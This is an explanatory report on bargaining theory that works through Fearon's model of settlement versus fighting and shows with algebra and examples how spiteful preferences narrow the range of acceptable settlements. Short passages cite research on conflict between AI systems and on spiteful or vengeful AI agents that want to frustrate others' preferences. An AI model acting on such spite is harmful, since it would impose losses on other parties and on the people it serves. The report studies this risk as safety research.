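# Spiteful preferences in bargaining: how they narrow the room for settlement and make threats credible

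## Why parties usually gain by settling instead of fighting

A party has spiteful preferences, which economists also call negatively interdependent, when it counts another party's loss as a gain for itself. These preferences matter in bargaining, where two parties want the same thing and can either agree on how to divide it or fight over it through a war, strike or lawsuit. Most theories of such disputes assume that both parties want to avoid the losses of a fight, and that both would therefore prefer some settlement to fighting. Spite weakens that assumption. To judge how much, we first need the standard theory, which leaves spite out.

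That theory developed in the study of war. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe a traditional view in which a war needed no explanation beyond a goal that the winner valued more than the cost of winning. From the mid-1990s, political scientists began asking why two sides who both know that a war will be expensive do not agree beforehand on roughly the division it would produce. Most later work builds on the version in James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which takes only a few lines of algebra.

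### The bargaining range

Two parties, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Whoever wins, fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, measured in the same units as the prize. A's expected payoff from fighting is therefore p − a, and B's is 1 − p − b.

Now suppose they settle, with A taking a share x and B taking the rest, 1 − x. Settling is better for A than fighting if x is more than p − a. It is better for B if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, that is, if x is less than p + b. So both parties do better by settling when x lies between p − a and p + b. These values of x form the bargaining range. Its lower end, p − a, is A's reservation share, the smallest share A would accept instead of fighting; B's reservation share is 1 − p − b.

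The range is (p + b) − (p − a) = a + b wide, which is the total cost of fighting. The parties can divide the whole prize if they settle but only 1 − a − b if they fight, so settling gives them an extra a + b to share.

If A and B are contesting a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and a fight would cost each side 10, then each expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Both would therefore accept any split that gives A from 40 to 60. An even split leaves each side 10 better off than fighting. A split that gives A 58 still benefits both, though A gains 18 and B only 2. Fearon's illustration has a prize of $100 and costs of $20 a side, which gives a range of $30 to $70, twice as wide because the fight costs twice as much.

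Changing the odds moves the range without narrowing it. If A's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, A can receive anything from 70 to 90, which is still 20 wide. Lake and Wan put the general point this way: power affects who gets more in a settlement, but not how likely war is. (There is a small exception at the extremes. With a 95 percent chance the range would run from 85 to 105, and A cannot receive more than the whole prize, so it stops at 100.)

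If each side gets a share equal to its chance of winning, both do better than by fighting, and nobody needs to know the costs to set the shares. A receives p instead of p − a, where a is its cost of fighting, and B gains in the same way. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, use this split to prove that both sides always have something better than war. They add that the split needs no treaty to enforce it unless striking first brings an advantage, since each side prefers its share to attacking.

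Fearon's result requires that there be some true probability that A would win, that the parties know there is one, that the prize be divisible, and that neither party be too fond of gambling. If each party values a share x at x squared, for example, half the prize is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. With an even chance of winning and costs of 0.1 on the same scale, the fight is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each, and each would need about 63 of the 100 to do as well by settling, so no division would satisfy both. A dislike of risk widens the range of possible settlements. If each party values a share at its square root, each will settle for as little as 16, and the range runs from 16 to 84. Fearon thinks that few leaders have been so fond of gambling, since losing a war can cost them the state, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception.

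### Why fights happen anyway

Wars, strikes and lawsuits still happen. If there is nearly always a range of divisions that both sides would prefer to fighting, something must keep them from finding one or sticking to it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this the inefficiency puzzle. The winner's gain does not solve the puzzle, because the winner could have gained more by taking the same share without the fight.

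One reason parties still fight is private information. Each side may know things about its own strength, or about how much a fight would hurt it, that the other does not. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli 2009) gives an example that fits the running numbers. Suppose A is either strong, winning three fights in four, or weak, winning one in four. B thinks the two equally likely, and only A knows which is true. A strong A expects 65 from fighting, so a settlement that is certain to keep the peace must give it at least 65. But a weak A can pass itself off as strong and get 65 too. That leaves B with at most 35, and B expects 40 from fighting, since it does not know which A it faces. So no settlement B would accept is certain to keep the peace, even though there would be a range of settlements 20 wide that both sides preferred to fighting if B knew A's strength. If the two sides' costs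 of fighting had added up to more than 25, instead of 20, B would have accepted a settlement that satisfied even a strong A.

A cannot convince B that it is strong just by saying so, because a weak A would say the same, and B knows this. Fearon's historical case is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put the chances at even if Japan attacked at once, and he had far better intelligence on Russian forces in the region than the Russians had on his. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining the plan of attack might have spoiled it. In the model, the range disappears once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 + a + b. With costs of 10 each, that happens as soon as both put their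 chances above 60 percent.

Another answer is that the parties may agree on every fact and still be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose a prize of 100 is at stake in each of three rounds, and a fight settles all the remaining rounds at a single cost of 10 to each side. The odds are even now, but after the first round A's chance of winning will rise to 90 percent. Fighting at the start gives each side 140, while splitting every round evenly would give each 150, so both prefer the split. But after the first round, A can get 170 by fighting for the last two prizes, against 100 from honouring the deal. It will therefore insist on at least 170, leaving B no more than 30. Even if A gives up the entire first prize, B ends with at most 130, so B fights at the start. Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a case fights because of the peace it would later have to accept,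 and need not fear a later attack. Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown, which is roughly that one side's payoff from fighting grows by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. In the example, A's payoff from fighting grows by 30, from 140 to 170, and the two sides would save 20.

An advantage to striking first can also leave no settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. If whoever attacks first wins 65 percent of the time, each side must get at least 55 of a prize worth 100 to hold back, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common, and he finds no sign that leaders reasoned that way even in July 1914.

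Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, cannot be divided. If one side must take the whole prize, the other gets nothing, which is worse than the 40 it expects from fighting. Fearon accepts that indivisibility could in principle prevent a settlement but finds it a weak explanation in practice, since the parties can usually add money or another issue to even things out. Powell argues that it is not a separate cause of fighting, because the parties could toss a coin for the prize. Each would then expect 50, against 40 from fighting, so both prefer the toss. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still expect 40 by fighting. Unless something binds the loser to the result, the toss will not prevent a fight, so the obstacle is again that the parties cannot commit themselves. A coin toss would also give the gamblers who needed 63 apiece a peaceful option they prefer, since it offers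 the same odds as the fight without the losses and is worth 0.5 to them, against 0.4 for fighting.

Two parties can also fight because each has committed to a demand before learning what the other has done. In the running example, 60 is the most that either side can demand without making the other prefer to fight. Suppose that each irrevocably commits to demanding 60. Either demand alone would have succeeded, but together they come to 120, so the two sides fight and each ends up with 40. Baliga and Sjöström describe models in which an attempt at such a commitment succeeds only with probability q. If an attempt lowers a side's payoff only slightly, both sides make one, and war follows with probability q squared, although neither side chose it.

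Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* emphasizes this miscoordination in its account of conflict between AI systems with general abilities. Clifton adopts Fearon's causes and notes that such systems might be much better than states at overcoming them. For instance, a system could let its counterpart inspect a copy of it, or could build a successor to carry out a treaty. These abilities would not by themselves prevent incompatible commitments, because each system still has to choose its commitments while unsure of the other's. Greater power to commit could even make the problem worse. Clifton suggests that commitments with a fallback for when they clash would help somewhat.

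Even a narrow range contains settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, but bargaining can fail more easily when the range is narrow. In the examples above, it failed only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 1 plus the total cost of fighting, or if the gain from bluffing, waiting or striking first exceeded that total cost. Lower costs reduce each of these thresholds. Fearon writes that a smaller range probably aggravates whatever other causes of war are present and may make it harder to overcome the problem of private information.

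### Threats that a party would not want to carry out

Parties often bargain by making threats. In the simplest threat, one party demands a payment t and says it will do harm h to the other if it is not paid. Carrying out the threat costs the threatener k. A target that believes the threat should pay if t is less than h and it expects payment to prevent the harm.

A threat is credible when the threatener would want to carry it out if the target refused. Suppose A holds 45 of the 100 and B holds 55, and A threatens to fight unless B hands over another 10. A fight would leave each with an expected 40, so B would lose 15 and A would lose 5. B would rather give up 10 than lose 15, but it can predict that if it refuses, A will keep its 45 rather than fight for 40. B therefore refuses. If A had held only 30, it would have expected to gain 10 by fighting, and B would have had good reason to take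 the threat seriously.

An empty threat can still be part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither party gains by changing its own plan alone. If A plans to fight after a refusal, B's best reply is to pay, and if B pays, A never has to fight, so A loses nothing by planning to. According to a research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation, this is the motive for a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires each party's plan to be its best course at every point that play could reach. A's plan fails this requirement because fighting would not be A's best course after a refusal.

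Threats of this kind work only if the threatener can change what it will want to do after a refusal, or can give up the choice. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that some threats are convincing by themselves, while others have to be made convincing. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had just rechecked whether this was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over its attack on Poland was a matter of policy, and harder to take for granted. A government can stake its reputation on a threat, or put soldiers where withdrawing them would be humiliating, so that backing down would be worse for it than fighting. In the example, A would have to lose more than 5 by backing down.

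All these calculations assume that each party cares only about its own payoff. Fearon notes this assumption briefly when he says that war is wasteful unless states enjoy fighting for its own sake. When A compares 40 from a fight with 50 from a settlement, the 10 that B would lose by fighting matters to A only because it makes B willing to concede up to 60. Likewise, when A chooses between keeping 45 and fighting for 40, it ignores the harm of 15 to B. If A were willing to give up some of its own payoff to make B lose, it would count B's losses in both comparisons.

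## What it means to count another's loss as a gain

The simplest way for A to count B's losses is to subtract a fixed multiple of B's payoff from its own:

A's utility = A's payoff − α × B's payoff

"Payoff" here means material payoff, the resources a party ends up with, leaving aside its feelings about the other party. Utility is the number that ranks outcomes for A with those feelings included. The multiple α is A's spite weight, the number of units of its own payoff A would give up to make B lose one unit. B's spite weight is β. When both weights are zero, each party cares only about its own payoff, as in the standard theory.

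### Reading a spite weight from a choice

Suppose A can pay 1 to make B lose 4. Paying changes A's utility by −1 + 4α, where α is A's spite weight, so if A pays and gets nothing else out of it, α must be at least 0.25. If A then turns down a chance to pay 1 to make B lose 2, α is at most 0.5. Offers at prices between these two would narrow the range further.

When the weight α is 1, A cares only about the gap between the two payoffs. When α is above 1, A would accept a loss larger than the one it inflicts on B. When α is below zero, A is altruistic and would give up some of its own payoff to make B better off. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, uses a formula of this kind for laboratory bargaining over small sums. He lets people range from altruistic to spiteful but assumes that nobody cares more about an opponent's money than about their own, which keeps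 α below 1.

Levine warns that the weight in the formula depends on the units, so it means something only if both payoffs are on a common scale. If we counted A's payoff in dollars and B's in cents, the same feelings would give a weight a hundred times smaller. He also treats the straight-line form as a convenient approximation that would not suit large stakes. In a war, a party's willingness to accept losses in order to inflict them could easily change as its own losses mounted.

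### Caring about rank, or about inequality

With a fixed weight, the most A would give up to impose a given loss on B is the same whether A is ahead or behind. Economists have proposed formulas in which this amount varies.

A party may count another's loss as a gain because it wants to do well compared with everyone else. *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1997) defines a player's relative payoff as its own payoff divided by the average payoff in the game. Players who want both their own payoff and their relative payoff to be high end up materially richer, in many games, than players who pursue only their own payoff. *Negatively interdependent preferences* (Ok and Koçkesen, 2000) provides a foundation for including relative position in a model of preferences. It assumes that people want a better position than their peers, without specifying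 what confers status, and combines this with standard assumptions about choice to derive a formula containing relative income.

Any formula that rises with both a party's own payoff and its relative payoff fits this description. One example is the product of the two. If A has 40 and B has 60, the average is 50, so A's relative payoff is 40/50, or 0.8, and its utility is 32. If A pays 1 to make B lose 4, they have 39 and 56, A's relative payoff rises to about 0.82, and its utility rises slightly to 32.02, so A pays. If A has 20 and B has 80, the same payment lowers A's utility from 8 to 7.6, so A refuses. A party with a small share of the total raises its relative payoff only a little by reducing the other's payoff, and a party with nothing can't raise it at all this way, because its relative payoff is zero whatever the other has.

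Concern for rank also becomes a weaker motive for spite as the group grows. Suppose ten parties have 50 each and one pays 1 to make another lose 4. The average falls to 49.5, but the payer has only 49, so its relative payoff also falls, to below 1. With only two parties, the same payment would have left the payer ahead, with 49 against 46.

Another kind of formula describes people who dislike inequality. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) argue that if some people care about equity, that can explain why bargainers often do not exploit their power and why people pay to punish free-riders. In their formula, a person loses utility in proportion to the gap in payoffs, at one rate when behind and a separate rate when ahead.

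In *Distribution*, Collins works through an ultimatum game with rates of 0.5 when behind and 0.25 when ahead. One player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. A responder that accepts an offer of x below $5 gets a utility of x − 0.5 × (10 − 2x), which is negative when x is below $2.50, so it rejects $2 and accepts $3.

These rates convert into spite weights. When A is behind, its utility is 1.5 times its own payoff minus 0.5 times B's, which ranks outcomes the same way as a spite weight of one third. When A is ahead, its utility is 0.75 times its own payoff plus 0.25 times B's, and A would give up 1 to let B have 3 more. The table shows the spite weight each formula implies at three starting points. A negative number means A would give up some of its own payoff to help B.

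| A's payoff and B's payoff | Fixed weight | Own payoff × relative payoff | Dislike of inequality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 and 40 | 0.25 | 0.43 | −0.33 |
| 40 and 60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 20 and 80 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

The party that dislikes inequality has reason to harm the other only while it is behind. A party with a fixed spite weight will keep doing harm after the two are level, as long as it gives up little enough of its own payoff. The first party's spite weight also never reaches 1, however much it minds being behind, because disliking being behind at a rate of r is equivalent to a spite weight of r/(1 + r).

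Both accounts predict that people will reject low offers in the ultimatum game, so the game cannot distinguish between them. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, add that the responder can harm only someone who is ahead and has just given offence. They ran 29 games with 467 participants in which these two conditions could occur separately. Participants more often made the other player worse off, with no gain to themselves, when this widened the gap between their payoffs than when it narrowed it. Charness and Rabin acknowledge that other explanations could account for this difference, but conclude that earlier work had exaggerated dislike of inequality as a motive.

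### When each party cares how the other feels

So far, A has cared about B's payoff. A might instead care about how satisfied B is, which also depends on B's feelings about A. A's utility is then A's payoff minus α times B's *utility*, and B's utility is B's payoff minus β times A's utility, so each side's utility depends on the other's.

Suppose A and B each have a utility equal to their own payoff minus 0.5 times the other's utility, and A loses 1 unit of payoff. A's utility falls by 1, which raises B's by 0.5. That lowers A's by another 0.25, which raises B's by a further 0.125, and so on. Each round is a quarter as large as the one before, so in total A's utility falls by about 1.33 and B's rises by about 0.67.

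Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, solve the two equations in general. In the notation used here, the result is

A's utility = (A's payoff − α × B's payoff) / (1 − αβ)

and B's utility has the same form. They require the product αβ to be less than 1. The bottom of the fraction is then a positive constant, and dividing by a positive constant does not change how A ranks outcomes or gambles. Two parties with fixed weights therefore make the same choices whether they care about each other's payoffs or each other's feelings, as long as the product stays below 1. The condition limits the two weights jointly. A party can have a weight of 3 if the other's is 0.25.

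Above 1, the solution no longer describes spite. Let both weights be 2. A loss of 1 to A sets off rounds of 2, 4, 8 and so on, which keep growing. The equations still have a solution, but the denominator is 1 − 4 = −3, so every sign flips. A's utility becomes minus one third of its own payoff plus two thirds of B's, and the same holds for B with the roles reversed. The equations therefore imply that each party wants to be poorer and wants the other to be richer, even though both are spiteful.

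Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, illustrate the absurdity with Hatfield and McCoy, who detest each other and enjoy their own whiskey, of which each can drink up to one unit. With weights of 2, the solved utilities lead both men to drink nothing and get a utility of zero, although each would get a utility of one third if both drank a full unit. When the product of the weights is exactly 1, the equations may have no solution. If both weights are 1, for instance, the two utilities must add up to both A's payoff and B's, which is impossible unless the payoffs are equal.

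Ray and Vohra rule out such cases with a condition they call coherence. For any set of actions, the utilities must have exactly one solution, and very large utilities must shrink when they are fed back through the equations. With two parties, this is stricter than requiring the product of the two weights to be below 1. Heifetz and colleagues point out that it excludes weights such as 3 and 0.25, because a weight above 1 can enlarge a utility in one step even though the utility shrinks over two. They also consider requiring the product to lie between −1 and 1. The lower limit matters when one party is spiteful and the other sympathetic, which makes the product negative. If the product is below −1, the solved utilities have sensible signs, but even a tiny error in judging how the other feels grows with each round.

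These conditions do not limit how much two parties can hate each other. If A and B would each give up 2 to make the other lose 1, the formula with weights on payoffs can still describe them, but the formula with weights on utilities fails. (The same product also marks the point at which settlement becomes impossible, but for a reason unrelated to feedback.) Ray and Vohra say that coherence is not always desirable, and defend it only where people affect each other through their utilities alone.

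The main result is that every equilibrium of a coherent game of this kind is efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The proof assumes that A's actions affect B only by changing how A fares. It doesn't cover fights, in which A's attack destroys B's resources directly. The result therefore doesn't show that spiteful parties waste nothing.

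### Other reasons to prefer a fight

Parties can turn down reasonable settlements without being spiteful. The gamblers of the previous section wanted to fight for the chance of winning everything, and would not have given up anything to make the other side lose. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) treats risk-seeking and excessive concern for honour or status as motives separate from spite that also make conflict more likely.

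Clifton defines unforgivingness as a preference for punishing the other side indefinitely over accepting anything but the preferred settlement. Suppose that A insists on 60 of the prize of 100 and B offers 59. An unforgiving A refuses and fights, expecting 40. A loses 19 by refusing, while B loses only 1, since B would have kept 41 and now expects 40. Spite alone could explain the refusal only if A's weight on B's losses were above 19. But if B concedes the full 60, an unforgiving A is satisfied and would not give up even 1 to make B lose 4, whereas a spiteful party with a weight of 0.5 would.

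Two unforgiving parties with different settlements in mind will fight as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. Clifton puts unforgivingness at one extreme of the preferences that make conflict likely, along with "pure spite". A purely spiteful party acts as though its only aim were to minimize the other's utility. He thinks both are unlikely, but he cites a model by Abreu and Sethi in which a minority of unforgiving bargainers can survive evolutionary competition because being more rational carries a penalty.

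A party that pays 1 to make another lose 4 may only want a reputation that will bring it better offers later, in which case a spite weight inferred from the payment would be too high. Fehr and Schmidt, in a 2006 handbook chapter, describe an experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher that separated the two motives. Each person played ten ultimatum games against ten different opponents, under two conditions. In one, proposers knew nothing about the responder's past, so rejecting an offer could not bring the responder better offers later. In the other, proposers could see the responder's full record, so a reputation for toughness could. Slightly more than 80 percent of the 72 responders demanded more when their record was visible.

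The responders' behaviour changed almost as soon as the condition did. Fehr and Schmidt take this as evidence against the view that people reject low offers from strangers only out of habits formed with people they will meet again. The responders evidently knew the difference, so a rejection that could not earn them a reputation is better evidence of a taste for punishing, though not yet of spite towards people who have done nothing wrong.

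### Spite towards anyone, and spite after an offence

Macé and colleagues, writing about AI systems, call an agent spiteful if it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. An agent with generalized spite wants to harm others regardless of what they have done. A vengeful agent's spite is conditional, since it wants to harm those it believes have wronged it or broken a norm. An agent may also be spiteful only towards members of a particular group. The definition excludes agents that punish only to deter.

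A model of conditional spite needs a weight on the other's payoff that can change. Charness and Rabin give a person one such weight when ahead and another when behind, and lower both by a fixed amount if the other has misbehaved. Someone who starts out caring slightly about the other can therefore become spiteful after an offence. If the weights are 0.9 on their own payoff and 0.1 on the other's, a drop of 0.3 in the second changes them to 1.2 and −0.2, which is a spite weight of one sixth (0.2/1.2). Such a person would now pay 1 to make the offender lose 7, but not to make the offender lose 4.

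In Levine's model, the weight depends on what a person believes about the other's character. He adopted this version because fixed weights did not fit the ultimatum game. If responders were as spiteful as their rejections implied, proposers from the same population should have demanded considerably more than they did. Less spite is enough to explain the rejections if responders take a large demand as a sign of a spiteful proposer. In the simplest case of his formula, a person's effective weight is the average of their own and the one they attribute to the other. Someone with no spite of their own would then apply a weight of 0.25 to an opponent whose weight they estimate at 0.5.

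Conditional spite is easy to miss. If A places no weight on B's losses until B refuses a demand, A will not give up anything to harm B before the refusal, so a test made before the dispute would find no spite.

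## How spite narrows the range of acceptable settlements

A fixed spite weight is the easiest kind to add to Fearon's bargaining model because the algebra stays linear. Suppose A and B know each other's spite weights and the odds and costs of fighting, so that only their preferences differ from the standard case.

### The new limits

If they settle and A takes a share x of the prize, B gets 1 − x. A subtracts α times B's payoff from its own, so its utility from settling is

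x − α(1 − x) = (1 + α)x − α

If they fight, A expects p − a and B expects 1 − p − b, where p is A's chance of winning and a and b are the two sides' costs. A's utility is then

(p − a) − α(1 − p − b) = (1 + α)p − α − (a − αb)

The second expression has p where the first has x, and it subtracts a − αb, which is A's felt cost of fighting. A loses a in the fight, but B loses b, and A counts each unit that B loses as a gain of α. With costs of 10 each and a spite weight of 0.5, B's loss is worth 5 to A, so A's felt cost is 5 instead of 10.

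A prefers to settle when the first expression is larger than the second, which happens when

x > p − (a − αb)/(1 + α)

The right-hand side is A's new reservation share. The same steps for B, with β in place of α, show that B prefers to settle when

x < p + (b − βa)/(1 + β)

so the right-hand side here is the most that B will concede. If both weights are zero, the limits go back to p − a and p + b. Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives the width of the range:

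(a + b)(1 − αβ) / ((1 + α)(1 + β))

The width of the range does not depend on A's chance of winning, so a shift in power moves the range without narrowing it, as in the standard theory.

We can reach the same result by looking at what each side gains from settling. Settling saves the two sides a + b in total, and the terms determine how they split it. A selfish A will accept any positive share, while a spiteful A will settle only if its own gain is more than α times B's gain. If α is 0.5 and the saving is 20, A must gain more than half as much as B, so it needs more than about 6.7 of the 20.

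In general, A needs a fraction α/(1 + α) of the saving and B needs a fraction β/(1 + β). The bargaining range is whatever remains after both have taken out these minimum amounts. (If the two fractions add up to 1, nothing remains.)

### Why a spiteful party holds out for more

A party that settles for a smaller share of the prize than its chance of winning gives up some of the prize to avoid the costs of fighting. A selfish A with an even chance will accept as little as 40, giving up 10 units of the prize to save 10 in costs. Spite makes this trade worse for A in two ways.

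Each unit A concedes goes to B, so spite raises A's loss from conceding it from 1 to 1 + α. If A resented B's share of the prize but did not care about B's losses from fighting, then with α = 0.5 each unit conceded would hurt A by 1.5. A would therefore concede only 6.7 to avoid losing 10 in a fight, and its reservation share would be 43.3.

Spite also lowers A's felt cost of fighting to 5, because A welcomes B's losses. If this were the only change, A would concede at most 5, and its reservation share would be 45. With both changes, A will concede at most 5/1.5, or 3.3, so its reservation share is 46.7.

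A's reservation share can exceed its chance of winning only if A takes pleasure in B's losses. A party that merely resents conceding will still concede something to save its own costs, however strong the resentment. But when αb is larger than a, A's felt cost of fighting is negative, so A will settle only for a share larger than its chance of winning.

At that point, A's resentment of B's share makes A easier to satisfy. With a weight of 3, A's felt cost of fighting is 10 − 30 = −20. If A valued extra units of the prize only at face value, it would need 70 to give up the fight. But each extra unit is worth 4 to A, 1 for having it and 3 because B does not, so A needs only 5 extra units and will settle for 55.

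Macé and colleagues describe both mechanisms, writing that a spiteful agent minds less when a conflict destroys resources on both sides, and finds winning more rewarding because the other side ends up with less. But a spiteful party also finds losing more painful. With a weight of 0.5, and leaving out the resources that fighting destroys, winning gives A a utility of 100 and losing gives it −50. At even odds the average is 25, the same as the utility of an even split (50 − 25). Spite therefore doesn't make the gamble more attractive than a split that matches the odds. It widens the gap between winning and losing, which makes the resources destroyed by fighting small by comparison.

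### The running example

The table applies the formulas to a prize of 100 with an even chance of winning and fighting costs of 10 on each side.

| Who is spiteful | A's felt cost | B's felt cost | Range of A's share | Width | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 40 to 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Only A, weight 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 46.7 to 60 | 13.3 | 53.3 |
| Only A, weight 1 | 0 | 10 | 50 to 60 | 10 | 55 |
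| Only A, weight 3 | −20 | 10 | 55 to 60 | 5 | 57.5 |
| Both, weight 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 46.7 to 53.3 | 6.7 | 50 |

When only A is spiteful, the upper end of the range stays at 60, because B still cares only about its own payoff and will accept any settlement that gives it at least the 40 it expects from fighting. The range loses its lower part, which held the worst settlements for A, so the remaining settlements are better for A on average. A may not end up better off, however, because a narrower range also makes a fight more likely.

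In the row with a weight of 3, A will accept a loss to impose a smaller one on B. Suppose B offers A 54 and keeps 46. If A refuses and they fight, each expects 40, so A loses 14 and B loses 6. A counts B's loss as a gain of 18, so it refuses. A selfish A would accept 54, and even this A would accept 56. However large A's weight becomes, its reservation share stays below 60 in this example. At 60, B would keep only the 40 it expects from a fight, so A could not take anything more from B by fighting.

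When both sides have a spite weight of 0.5, each removes a third of the original range from the end that is best for the other, so the midpoint stays at 50. The midpoint also stays the same when the two sides have different costs. Suppose fighting costs A 5 and B 15. Without spite, the range runs from 45 to 65, with a midpoint of 55. If both have a weight of 0.5, it runs from 51.7 to 58.3, and the midpoint is still 55. If A's weight is 0.5 but B's is only 0.25, A removes a third of the range and B a fifth, so the midpoint moves in A's favour, though by less than if B had no spite.

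The example with unequal costs also shows that the same spite weight can affect the two parties' willingness to fight differently. A's felt cost is 5 − 7.5 = −2.5, while B's is 15 − 2.5 = 12.5. A's felt cost falls to zero at a weight of only one third, but B's does so only at a weight of 3. In the standard theory, B's cost has no effect on the least A will accept, but if A is spiteful, a higher cost to B raises that amount.

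Higher costs still make settlement easier overall. If only A is spiteful, with a weight of 0.5, and the cost to B rises from 10 to 20, A's reservation share rises from 46.7 to 50. But B will concede up to 70 instead of 60, so the range of acceptable settlements widens from 13.3 to 20.

### When the parties choose how hard to fight

So far, the costs of fighting have been fixed. In practice, a party can choose how much to spend on a war or a lawsuit, and a spiteful party has a reason to spend more because winning matters more to it. Heavier spending would raise the total cost of fighting, which by itself widens the range of acceptable settlements and could undo some of the narrowing.

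*Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2015) analyses both effects together. In its model, n players, such as neighbouring states, are randomly paired. Each pair can either accept a fixed division of a prize or fight. In a fight, each side chooses how much to spend. Its chance of winning depends on its strength and its share of the total spending, and neither side gets its spending back.

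Konrad and Morath then ask which decision rules would survive if the rules of successful players spread. A player's success depends on its payoff compared with the average payoff of the other n − 1 players. If A makes its opponent lose 1, that average falls by 1/(n − 1). A player that follows a surviving rule therefore behaves as though it had a spite weight of 1/(n − 1) towards its opponent. Their reservation share is the same as the one above with this weight and equal costs for the two sides.

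With a prize of 100 and two equally strong players, selfish players would spend 25 each, expect 25 each from the fight, and accept any division from 25 to 75. With four players in the population, the spite weight is one third. Each side now spends 33.3 and expects only 16.7 from fighting, yet neither will accept less than 33.3, so the range runs from 33.3 to 66.7. The range would have been 25 wide if each side had still spent 25. The extra spending widens it to 33.3, which is still narrower than the selfish players' range of 50. Konrad and Morath show that the surviving rule is more demanding than the selfish one for any finite number of players.

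In their example with unequal strength, spite can rule out an even split. Suppose one player has two thirds of the fighting strength and there are again four players in the population. If both are selfish, the stronger player accepts anything above 44.4, so they can agree on an even split. Under the surviving rules, the stronger player needs 51.9, so it would rather fight than split the prize evenly. The weaker player's minimum also rises, from 11.1 to 18.5.

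Konrad and Morath point to laboratory contests in support. In an experiment by Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, players could take half of a fixed sum or compete for all of it, and the stronger players often refused the half even though they earned much less by competing. One version of the experiment corresponds to a strength of 0.6 in the model. By the formula, a player of that strength would demand 60 in a population of two, but only 48 in a population of three, and so would accept the even split in the larger population. The model therefore explains the refusals only if players compared themselves with their opponent alone, which amounts to a spite weight of 1. Stronger players may also have refused because they enjoyed winning or thought their strength entitled them to more than half.

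### Earlier versions of the argument

The economist Jack Hirshleifer listed preferences among the causes of conflict. In *Conflict and Settlement*, Hirshleifer (1991) defines conflict as intense competition in which the contenders try to disable or destroy each other, or even turn each other into a source of supplies, and he counts strikes and lawsuits as non-violent examples. Under this definition, harming an opponent can simply be a way to get resources. The opening essay of his *The Dark Side of the Force* attributes crime and war mainly to ordinary self-interest, which he thinks can lead people to take goods as readily as to produce them.

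In *Theorizing about conflict*, Hirshleifer (1995) attributes the choice between conflict and settlement to preferences, opportunities and perceptions. In this report's terms, opportunities are what the parties can get by settling or fighting, given the odds and the costs, and perceptions are their beliefs about those amounts. Spite is a preference, and it can narrow the range of acceptable settlements even when the costs of fighting are high and both sides agree on the odds.

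Anderton (2007), in *Institutionalizing and Safeguarding Peace*, charts Hirshleifer's model with A's income on one axis and B's on the other. He lists "mutual malevolence" as a risk factor for violent conflict, along with over-optimism about war, high costs of settling, misjudging the returns from peace, and the commitment problem.

The running example fits on a chart of this kind. Fighting is the point where each side has 40, and the possible settlements lie on the line where the two incomes add up to 100. A selfish A prefers every point to the right of the fighting point, and a selfish B prefers every point above it, so both prefer the settlements in between. If A has a spite weight of 0.5, it needs 1 more for itself to make up for every 2 more that B receives. Its boundary, which was vertical, now slopes to the right and meets the settlement line where A receives 46.7. If B is spiteful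 too, its boundary slopes upwards in the same way. Both sides still prefer the settlements between the two boundaries to fighting, but the boundaries are now closer together.

Hirshleifer asks whether sympathy between the parties makes them more likely to settle peacefully. In this model, sympathy widens the range of acceptable settlements. If A would give up 1 so that B could have 4 more, A's weight is −0.25 and A will settle for as little as 33.3. A selfish B will still concede up to 60, so the range is 26.7 wide instead of 20.

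Scholars of international relations debated a related idea, "relative gains". Realists, who see states as rivals with no authority above them, claimed that states often turn down cooperation that would benefit them because they fear that others would benefit more. Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) used realism to criticize liberal institutionalists, who were more hopeful that international institutions could help states cooperate.

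A simple way to model this concern is to let a state lose k units of utility for every unit it is behind the other side and gain k for every unit it is ahead. This is equivalent to a spite weight of k/(1 + k), as is the dislike of being behind in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, so the weight is always below 1. If both states have a k of 1, their weights are 0.5 and the range in the running example is 46.7 to 53.3. A larger k can shrink the range to almost nothing but never eliminates it.

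Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that a concern for relative gains impedes cooperation in far fewer situations than realists supposed. He agreed that it does so between two states, but found that it matters much less if their absolute gains do not already put them in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by not cooperating whatever the other does. He found that the effect was weaker still with more than two states.

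The bargaining formula similarly implies that the range of acceptable settlements widens as the number of states grows. Suppose each of n states compares itself with the average of all the others, so that its spite towards any one of them has a weight of 1/(n − 1). If fighting costs each side 10, two states with no others to compare themselves with have only one division, 50 each, that both would accept rather than fight. In a group of four, the range for any two states is 45 to 55. In a group of ten it is 42 to 58, close to the range of 40 to 60 without spite.

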